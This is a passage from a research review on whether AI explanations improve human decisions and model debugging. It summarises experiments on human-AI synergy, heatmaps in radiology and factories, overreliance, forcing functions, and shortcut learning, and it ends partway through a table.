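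The meta-analysis also leaves out some possible benefits. Haag excluded experiments in which people estimated a quantity, such as a price, or saw explanations only after a task, to help them with the next one. Accuracy results don't measure whether explanations saved time or effort.

More recent experiments fit the pattern. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw a prediction first and an explanation afterwards. After the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 33.67% when the prediction was wrong and went from 64.81% to 62.04% when it was right. If the explanations exposed mistakes, they should have helped most when the prediction was wrong, but the study found no evidence of this.

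Explanations written by language models can be fluent and convincing without being useful. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was about the same among people who also got a neutral explanation, and lower among those who got one designed to persuade.

### Whether people and models do better together

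An organisation might also want to know whether it needs both the person and the model. The combination shows synergy if it outperforms the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI outperformed people without it, with a pooled effect size of 0.64, but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

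Neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence had a significant effect on this shortfall, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should give both less attention. Their analysis agrees with Haag's, though their evidence about explanations is less direct because they were partly comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too.

It mattered much more whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, adding the AI produced synergy of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

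| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. If so, people most need help recognising the AI's mistakes in the tasks they are worst at. Models have improved much since these experiments, so the AI is probably now better alone in more tasks.

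The shortfall was also specific to decisions. In experiments where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average gain was 0.19, which could have been due to chance. In nearly all the experiments, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the results might have improved if the AI had handled only the parts of the task it was clearly better at, but only three experiments had divided the work in advance.

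### Whether feedback makes explanations useful

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. In a typical one, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice, and never found out which were correct. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that this could explain the poor results. People who learn the right answer after seeing each explanation could start to notice what explanations of wrong predictions look like.

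They reanalysed the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected and divided them by whether participants got outcome feedback, meaning the correct answer after each decision. For the conditions with explanations, the results were:

| Condition | Synergy | 95% credible interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

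The difference between the two is large, about 0.60 (0 to 0.94). In conditions without explanations, feedback didn't seem to matter. One would expect this if people use feedback to learn how to read explanations.

However, the evidence for a benefit is weak. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the 24 effect sizes come from at most ten of the 74 papers, since only ten had any condition with feedback. The result is also correlational, because none of the experiments assigned feedback at random. Those that provided it may have differed in other ways that made synergy easier. Berger and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded to their analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the effect never changed. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

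Even if such experiments confirm the result, it would not apply everywhere. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn well from prompt, accurate feedback and badly from late or noisy feedback. A factory worker can probably find out within minutes whether a circuit board works, while a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

### Experiments with experts

Most participants in the pooled experiments were not experts in the task, which might explain why they gained so little, since checking an explanation takes knowledge of the subject. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) therefore tested experts at tasks from their own work, comparing those who saw the AI's predictions with explanations to those who saw the predictions alone.

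In the first of two experiments, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a quality score from a model, where a low score meant a likely defect. The experiment randomly assigned workers to see the score alone or with a heatmap of the areas where the board seemed to deviate from a faultless one. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with the same kinds of help.

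Because defects and lesions were rare, the researchers used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty cases that people caught and the share of sound cases that they passed. The heatmaps improved it in both experiments:

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
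| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The gains were 7.7 points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and 4.7 points in radiology (1.1 to 8.3). The heatmaps didn't slow anyone down. About three-quarters of the factory workers with heatmaps did better than the model alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

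Factory workers with heatmaps followed more of the correct predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones. Radiologists with heatmaps also followed more correct predictions, but they overruled fewer wrong ones. They found no more lesions than radiologists who saw only the score, and improved only by raising fewer false alarms. Judging by their balanced accuracy, they correctly cleared about 77% of the X-rays without lesions, compared with 68% for radiologists without heatmaps.

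The figures for wrong predictions also rest on very few images. The models' scores imply that each model got only five images wrong, out of 200 circuit boards in one experiment and 50 X-rays in the other. A different set of mistakes might have been easier or harder to spot.

Another experiment compared two kinds of explanation among 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was correct in six cases and wrong in two. Some saw boxes drawn around the suspicious areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time, and those who saw a typical X-ray were right 85.3% of the time. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes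 also accepted advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none, because every physician got one or the other.

Experts don't always benefit from explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed an experiment with dermatologists and found that AI advice with explanations was no better than AI advice alone. A method that combined independent judgments from people and the AI raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. This method was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 sets of results from several experiments. People who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice are more likely to make different mistakes from the AI, which makes combining the two judgments worthwhile.

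### What the successful experiments have in common

The heatmaps and boxes directed people to a place they could inspect for themselves. If a heatmap highlights an empty spot on a circuit board, the worker can see that a component is missing and doesn't have to trust the model. If it highlights a spot where nothing is wrong, the worker can ignore the warning. A shadow on an X-ray is harder to check, because it may or may not be a lesion.

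Expertise may matter less than how easy the explanation is to check. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory experiment with people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as they had for the factory workers. This is evidence against the idea that the pooled results are poor mainly because the participants were lay people.

The successful experiments also used models that were usually right, so people may have improved simply by following the models more often. This could account for the whole gain in radiology, where the model's balanced accuracy was 82.2% and radiologists who saw only its score reached 79.1%. It is also consistent with the results for anaesthesiologists, who did better with Prescience than without it but worse than Prescience alone.

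The idea that people simply followed the model more often fits the factory workers less well, because they would then have overruled fewer of its mistakes. A third group shown randomly placed heatmaps, like the random highlighting in Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, would have helped settle the question.

To help people judge a prediction, an explanation also has to look worse when the prediction is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested written and visual explanations in medical imaging and found that they helped when the prediction and explanation were both correct or both wrong. Correct explanations misled people into agreeing with wrong predictions, and explanations full of errors lowered performance when the prediction was right.

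An explanation also needs to give people information they don't already have. Guo and colleagues suggest first testing people without explanations to see what their decisions miss, then choosing explanations that fill the gap. In the factory, the heatmap showed workers where to look, which they couldn't learn from the quality score. But someone judging whether a book review is positive has already read the words a heatmap would highlight.

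### Evidence from workplaces

Field trials are scarce, even in medicine, where people often argue for explanations. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a systematic review from April 2026, covers 20 studies. Fifteen didn't mention explainability, and only two showed explanations to clinical staff. None tested whether staff understood the explanations or decided differently because of them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that prediction models are still largely unused at the bedside nearly a decade after Prescience, and lists the lack of prospective trials as one of the gaps in the evidence.

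One of the few field experiments took place at a large fashion company, whose employees decided how many products to send to each shop. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared an interpretable model with an uninterpretable one that performed about equally well. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the uninterpretable model and made better decisions with it.

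Interviews with 14 people at the company suggested a reason, which DeStefano and colleagues call overconfident troubleshooting. Employees who could follow the interpretable model's logic thought they understood the process better than they did, and overrode good recommendations. They seem to have accepted the black-box model partly because colleagues they respected had helped to develop and test it. The experiment shows that understanding a model can make people's decisions worse if it makes them too confident in their corrections. But it compared two different models, so we can't tell from it what would happen if the company added explanations to a black box.

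Managers at the fashion retailer Zara often ignored a system that recommended prices for clearance sales. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied when and why in *Believing in Analytics*. Zara later showed managers the revenue they had achieved and made that figure easier to interpret. According to IESE Business School, the managers who had overridden the system most then followed it more. Zara explained the results of the managers' own decisions without changing the model, which may be a cheaper way to get people to use a good system.

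Even when explanations would help, people may not want them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of default. In one experiment, explanations improved accuracy when combined with information that only the participant had, but participants still undervalued them. In another, participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women and non-white borrowers. They were more willing to read the explanations when these appeared purely financial.

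## Why explanations often fail to expose a wrong prediction

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and a heatmap shows that the prediction depended mainly on the patient's collarbones. Because pneumonia affects the lungs, a doctor who sees the heatmap should realise that the model has gone wrong and ignore its prediction. For the explanation to help, the doctor has to read it, compare it with what they know, notice the mismatch and make a better diagnosis than the model did. Experiments have found people failing at each step, which helps to explain why the average benefit of explanations is so small.

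### People often don't read the explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare ways of presenting explanations, but found that many participants barely looked at the explanations. The analysis included 283 participants, who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they made a first prediction, saw an AI's suggestion and made a final prediction. Most participants also saw how much each fact about the student, such as grades or debts, had affected the suggestion.

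In one case, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside the explanation. 87% of the participants who saw that case missed the instruction, though the researchers admit they hid it too well. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. They don't seem to have been careless, since those who decided quickly were at least as accurate as those who took longer.

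People spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. This is a sensible way to save time, but it leaves shared mistakes undiscovered. When a person and a model are both wrong, the explanation may be the only thing on the screen that could reveal the mistake, but people are least likely to read it then. Explanations can sometimes correct a shared mistake. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of people without medical training reading radiology reports, describes tasks in which people moved to the right answer after seeing the explanations, even though their own judgments and the AI's predictions had both been wrong.

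### Doctors with a biased model

Experts may fail to see what is wrong with an explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI, then six more with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

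One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmap for such a model highlights bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. The clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| Help | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
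|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were about 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but this could have been chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or none of it. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done better without the biased models.

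A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model's prediction but not why. To see the flaw, a clinician would have had to infer that the highlighted bones indicated age and that the model was using age instead of signs of disease. They would also have had to trust that inference more than a prediction from a system that had just given sensible advice about other patients.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

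Seeing how a model works can even make people worse at noticing its mistakes. In their apartment-price experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some people the model's weights and tested whether people could spot a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms an apartment had, so the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced.

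They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance:

| Experiment | People | Design | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices; people guessed the model's prediction before seeing it | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices scaled down to typical American levels | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they saw the model | No detectable difference |
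| 4 | 800 | No guessing; some people saw a warning about the unusual layout | Harmful without the warning, no detectable difference with it |

In the first two experiments, people also priced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model priced it more accurately than people with one, and those who could see the model's weights did worse than those given a black box.

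Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons for the harm. People who understood the model could predict its inflated price, and entering that figure may have pulled their own estimates upwards. But the harm remained in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's prediction. The researchers therefore favour information overload, in which the numbers drew attention away from the odd layout. This fits the finding that a warning removed the harm. However, the fourth experiment used only the two-input model, and a couple of weights is not much information. The visible arithmetic may instead have made the high price seem justified.

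The researchers could tell from the model's large weight on bathrooms which apartments it would overprice. The participants could see the same weight, but they were pricing one apartment at a time and not looking for faults in the model.

### Good reasons for a wrong answer

People sometimes read an explanation carefully and find nothing wrong with it, because real evidence can support a wrong prediction. A film review might praise the special effects and the theme before concluding that the film was terrible. If a model wrongly classifies the review as positive, its explanation can highlight the praise, and a reader may not check the rest of the review.

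In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this problem in the experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Some of the 1,626 participants judged book or beer reviews, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that nobody could do well just by following it. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its predictions and confidence, and some also saw explanations. These were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

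On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that supported its answer. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so these effects largely cancelled out. On book reviews, however, highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy. Participants were shown the right answer after each case, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

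The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was less confident than usual. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve, because a person who doubts an answer still has to find a better one. Explanations chosen by a human expert did no better. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument even for the wrong options, which shows how easy it is to argue for a wrong answer.

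People who notice a mismatch don't necessarily overrule the model either. *Knowing (not) to know* reports two experiments in which experts made predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Explanations changed the experts' behavior only when they showed that the AI's logic differed from the experts' own. The experts then became less confident in themselves and delegated more often and more effectively. Delegating was a good response here, but it could be harmful with a biased model, because experts can't tell from the disagreement alone whether they or the model are wrong.

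### Whether checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from it, rather than simply being prone to trust machines. In many earlier experiments, checking an explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, reading the highlighted parts of a short passage saves little effort over reading the whole passage.

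Researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the experiments, a simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only its answer, and others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes (50 rows by 50 columns), people who saw the route accepted wrong answers less often and were more accurate. When the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. When the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.

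Pay also affected how much people relied on the AI's wrong answers. In one experiment, 114 people earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other, and they relied on wrong answers less at the higher rate. If an AI is wrong in one maze out of four, even perfect checking adds at most 12.5 cents per maze on average at the higher rate, and a quarter of a cent at the lower. This suggests that people will check less as models improve, because with one error in a hundred mazes, checking would add at most half a cent per maze on average, even at the higher rate.

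The account is plausible, but it doesn't let us predict how hard a task must be before explanations help. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit in the medium-sized mazes and found none. They suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough, but the same could be said of any task where explanations don't help.

### Whether the answer can be checked at all

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to the solution of a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check, such as a route through a large maze. A sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, for example, lets a user confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. Most explanations in experiments instead describe how the model reached its answer, which usually doesn't show whether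 the answer is right.

To support this, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that explanations let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five, people and the AI together outperformed either alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, teams did just as well when people saw only the AI's predictions and confidence scores, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known, so the evidence would be more convincing if someone used their criterion to predict new results.

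Even when an explanation doesn't let people verify a prediction or spot a mistake, it can make their decisions more accurate by persuading them to follow good advice. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on loan applications with different kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, while feature attributions didn't. People found counterfactuals harder to understand, but relied on the AI more when it was right.

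Fok and Weld also think faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If a separate program drew the route after the AI had chosen an exit, the route would misrepresent how the AI made its choice, but a person could still use it to check the exit. They accept that faithful explanations may help with other tasks, such as repairing a model.

### The two accounts applied to a maze and an X-ray

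Both accounts predict that drawing the route through a maze will help, but they emphasize different things. Written directions describe the same route, so in principle they make the answer just as verifiable, yet they didn't reduce overreliance. Making an answer checkable is therefore of little use if checking it takes too much effort. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree.

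A drawn route that goes through a wall shows that the AI made a mistake, but the person still has to find the right exit. Fok and Weld expect that a single route wouldn't help someone decide which of three exits is closest, because the person couldn't tell whether another route was shorter. They proposed showing the shortest route to every exit, which would solve the problem, but nobody had tested this at the time.

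A diagnosis from a chest X-ray is hard to check with a heatmap. If the model predicts pneumonia and the heatmap highlights part of a lung, the doctor learns where the model found its evidence but not whether the patient has pneumonia or, say, heart failure. If the heatmap highlights bones, the model's reasoning was poor, but its prediction may still be correct. For example, the model may have relied on signs of age in an 85-year-old who does have pneumonia. Fok and Weld call this being right for the wrong reason. In either case, the doctor still has to make the diagnosis from the symptoms, laboratory results and image, so the heatmap saves little effort.

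Both accounts therefore predict that heatmaps will help little with this kind of diagnosis, as Jabbour and colleagues found. The neurosurgery experiment in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* had a similar result. The AI's predictions alone raised the 35 surgeons' accuracy to 87.7%, and heatmaps added only 0.8 points, which was not a significant improvement.

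Heatmaps can work better when the fault is visible in the highlighted area, as it was on the circuit boards in Senoner and colleagues' study. The same might be true of a fracture, if the doctor can see the break once they know where to look. Paying people more could make them look harder, but they still couldn't use a heatmap to confirm a diagnosis that depends on information outside the image.

### Making people think first

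Designers can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, instead of making explanations easier to check. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. People had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its choice of substitutes.

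When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people's choices were:

| Help | Right ingredient | AI's wrong ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | – | – |
| Explained suggestion, shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Explained suggestion, after a forcing function | 27% | 48% | 26% |

The forcing functions cut overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. About a quarter rejected the AI's mistake but made a different one. Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient about as often with the forcing functions (57%) as without them (56%), so they must have lost some accuracy when the AI was right. A similar trade-off may arise whenever people commit to an answer early. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who spent longer on their first choice were less likely to give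 it up when the AI disagreed.

People also rated the system about 0.3 points more complex on a five-point scale when it made them think first. Buçinca and colleagues worried that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, these people's rate of finding the best overall substitution rose from 2% to 11%. The others' rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient to replace (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy between people with high and low need for cognition, though they didn't use forcing functions. The evidence that forcing functions widen inequality is therefore weak.

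The trade-off is probably most worthwhile when missing the AI's errors could do serious harm. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the few cases where a system predicts that they will help, such as when the AI is uncertain. This would spare people the extra effort most of the time, but it wouldn't catch mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence.

### Fluent explanations

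Explanations may persuade people by their form alone. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no information about the prediction. Random highlighting served as a placebo in Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, and it produced most of the gain that real highlighting did. But the written directions through the maze, which people apparently found too tiresome to follow, made them no more likely to accept the AI's answer.

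How an explanation presents its information can matter as much as the information. Spillner and colleagues gave people the same feature attributions as coloured highlights in a table, a bar chart or a written text. When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, the text multiplied the odds that they would switch by about 6.5 compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 21.7). Highlights had no significant effect. Among people without experience of AI, those who read the text switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text made them trust the AI without helping them see when they should. People with experience of AI were more discerning, switching in 51.1% of cases when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. These comparisons between groups are only descriptive, since the researchers hadn't planned them.

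This problem matters more now that language models can explain any prediction in fluent prose. In the experiment on persuasive explanations described earlier, people who read a language model's attempt to persuade them were less likely to outperform the AI. Kruschel and colleagues used their deliberately weakened bicycle-rental model to test whether letting people ask questions would help them probe an explanation's weak points. Some participants could ask a chat assistant built on an OpenAI language model about the forecasts, while others had a fixed list of questions and answers. The groups did about equally well at forecasting, understanding the model and finding its errors. With only 42 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, and people made little use of either kind of help.

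Fok and Weld's argument suggests that conversation with an AI helps if it gives people something they can check. They list two experiments in which people discussed multiple-choice questions with an AI and did better together than either did alone. In another experiment, people answering questions about long documents got written reasons they couldn't easily verify, and these didn't help.

Citations could make a chatbot's answers easier to verify, because readers can look for the claim in the source. But Spillner and colleagues suspect, from their own experience, that people often notice that a chatbot has cited a source without paying much attention to its contents. If so, a citation could make readers more confident in a wrong answer, even though they would have found the mistake by opening the source.

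## Finding faults in a model before it does harm

A developer can study the whole model, compare thousands of cases and change the model before anyone uses it, whereas a doctor or loan officer sees one prediction at a time and usually has to decide quickly. Interpretability might therefore do more good during development than when someone is acting on a prediction. For that to happen, the developer has to see what the model relies on, recognise when that reliance is a mistake, and fix the model without creating new faults.

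### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s research project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks predicted best. On one dataset, a network rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

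Another model in the project consisted of rules that people could read. Under one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used this pattern to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that had kept such patients alive.

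The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they worried about what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care, and a network would recommend sending them home too. Nobody could check, so the researchers chose logistic regression. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

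Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the problem. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have scored well. Data from other hospitals wouldn't have helped either if those hospitals treated asthma patients the same way. Caruana (2017) points out that collecting the correct data would be unethical, since doctors would have to withhold treatment from asthma patients to see how many died.

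### Reading and editing an additive model

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a generalised additive model. This kind of model has a separate curve for each input and adds up the values:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of dying to the probability of surviving. β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for input xⱼ. In logistic regression, every curve is a straight line. The researchers also added terms for ten pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, for a total of 56. The model predicted deaths at least as well as the black-box models they compared it with.

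For example, a baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of −2.197. Being 86 years old adds 0.35. If the patient's other terms are all zero, the total is −1.847, and the risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.847) = 13.6%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the total, which raises the risk to at least about 30%.

The graph for asthma showed the familiar mistake of asthma lowering the predicted risk. A developer can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push the predictions up or down overall. But the data can't show how much asthma should raise the risk, so doctors would have to judge that.

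The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care, and recommend investigating before editing those terms in the model. This is good evidence that a readable model is valuable, because the graphs exposed possible faults that nobody had been looking for.

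Whether a pattern is a fault depends on how people will use the model. Caruana (2022) considers the unedited model right for a health insurer, which needs to predict what will happen to patients under usual care. The model becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

Additive models have limits as well. Their curves describe correlations, so they can change when a developer adds or removes an input and retrains. If someone removed asthma, part of its effect might reappear in the curve for wheezing. Large additive models are also hard to inspect. Caruana and colleagues built one with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They described only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. A dangerous term could easily go unnoticed in a model of that size.

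### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The asthma pattern reflected something real about patients' care. A model can also learn a shortcut, or spurious correlation, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built similar networks to find out what the networks had learned.

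Like many of the earlier researchers, they took X-rays with and without COVID-19 from different sources. The positive images came from a collection drawn from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore tell the two groups apart by any consistent difference between the sources. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

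Heatmaps helped explain why. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the edges of the image or the markers radiologists use to tell the left side of the body from the right. The researchers also trained networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, but often changed the markers and edges too.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the suspected shortcuts by editing images. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative one rose about a millionfold (13.85 in log odds). Fewer than 1% of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect when swapped. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image also made the network more likely to predict COVID-19, apparently because patients in the two sources were positioned differently.

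The Spanish images had already shown that something was wrong, and the explanations helped the researchers work out what. But DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing on outside data isn't enough, because a shortcut may work there too. The difference in patients' positions, for instance, also existed in the Spanish data. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from detecting signs of the disease.

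The discovery may not have prevented much harm directly. DeGrave told the trade magazine CLP that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the faulty models, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Faults that nobody suspects

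DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect their data. Researchers can test whether explanations reveal faults without such a clue by building models with known faults and seeing whether people notice them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort pictures of only sky or only bamboo with 97% accuracy. Heatmaps meant to show which parts of a picture influenced the network highlighted the background. They were less useful for finding mislabelled training pictures, because a picture's heatmap looked similar whether its label was right or wrong. Some heatmap methods also produced much the same result after the researchers replaced the weights in the network's upper layers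 with random numbers, so they couldn't have revealed damage to those layers.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. On a scale from 1 (definitely don't sell) to 5 (definitely sell), the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound classifier, depending on the type of heatmap, and 2 or 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most people noticed that that classifier's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected other faulty classifiers more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. People who can't judge the predictions themselves might pay more attention to the heatmaps.

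A second study tested whether people need to know what they are looking for. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Some saw heatmaps, and others saw the training examples that had most influenced a prediction. A third group saw concept scores, which measure how much a model depends on a feature that somebody has chosen in advance, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. The researchers warned some participants that the model might rely on a spurious feature. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

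| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
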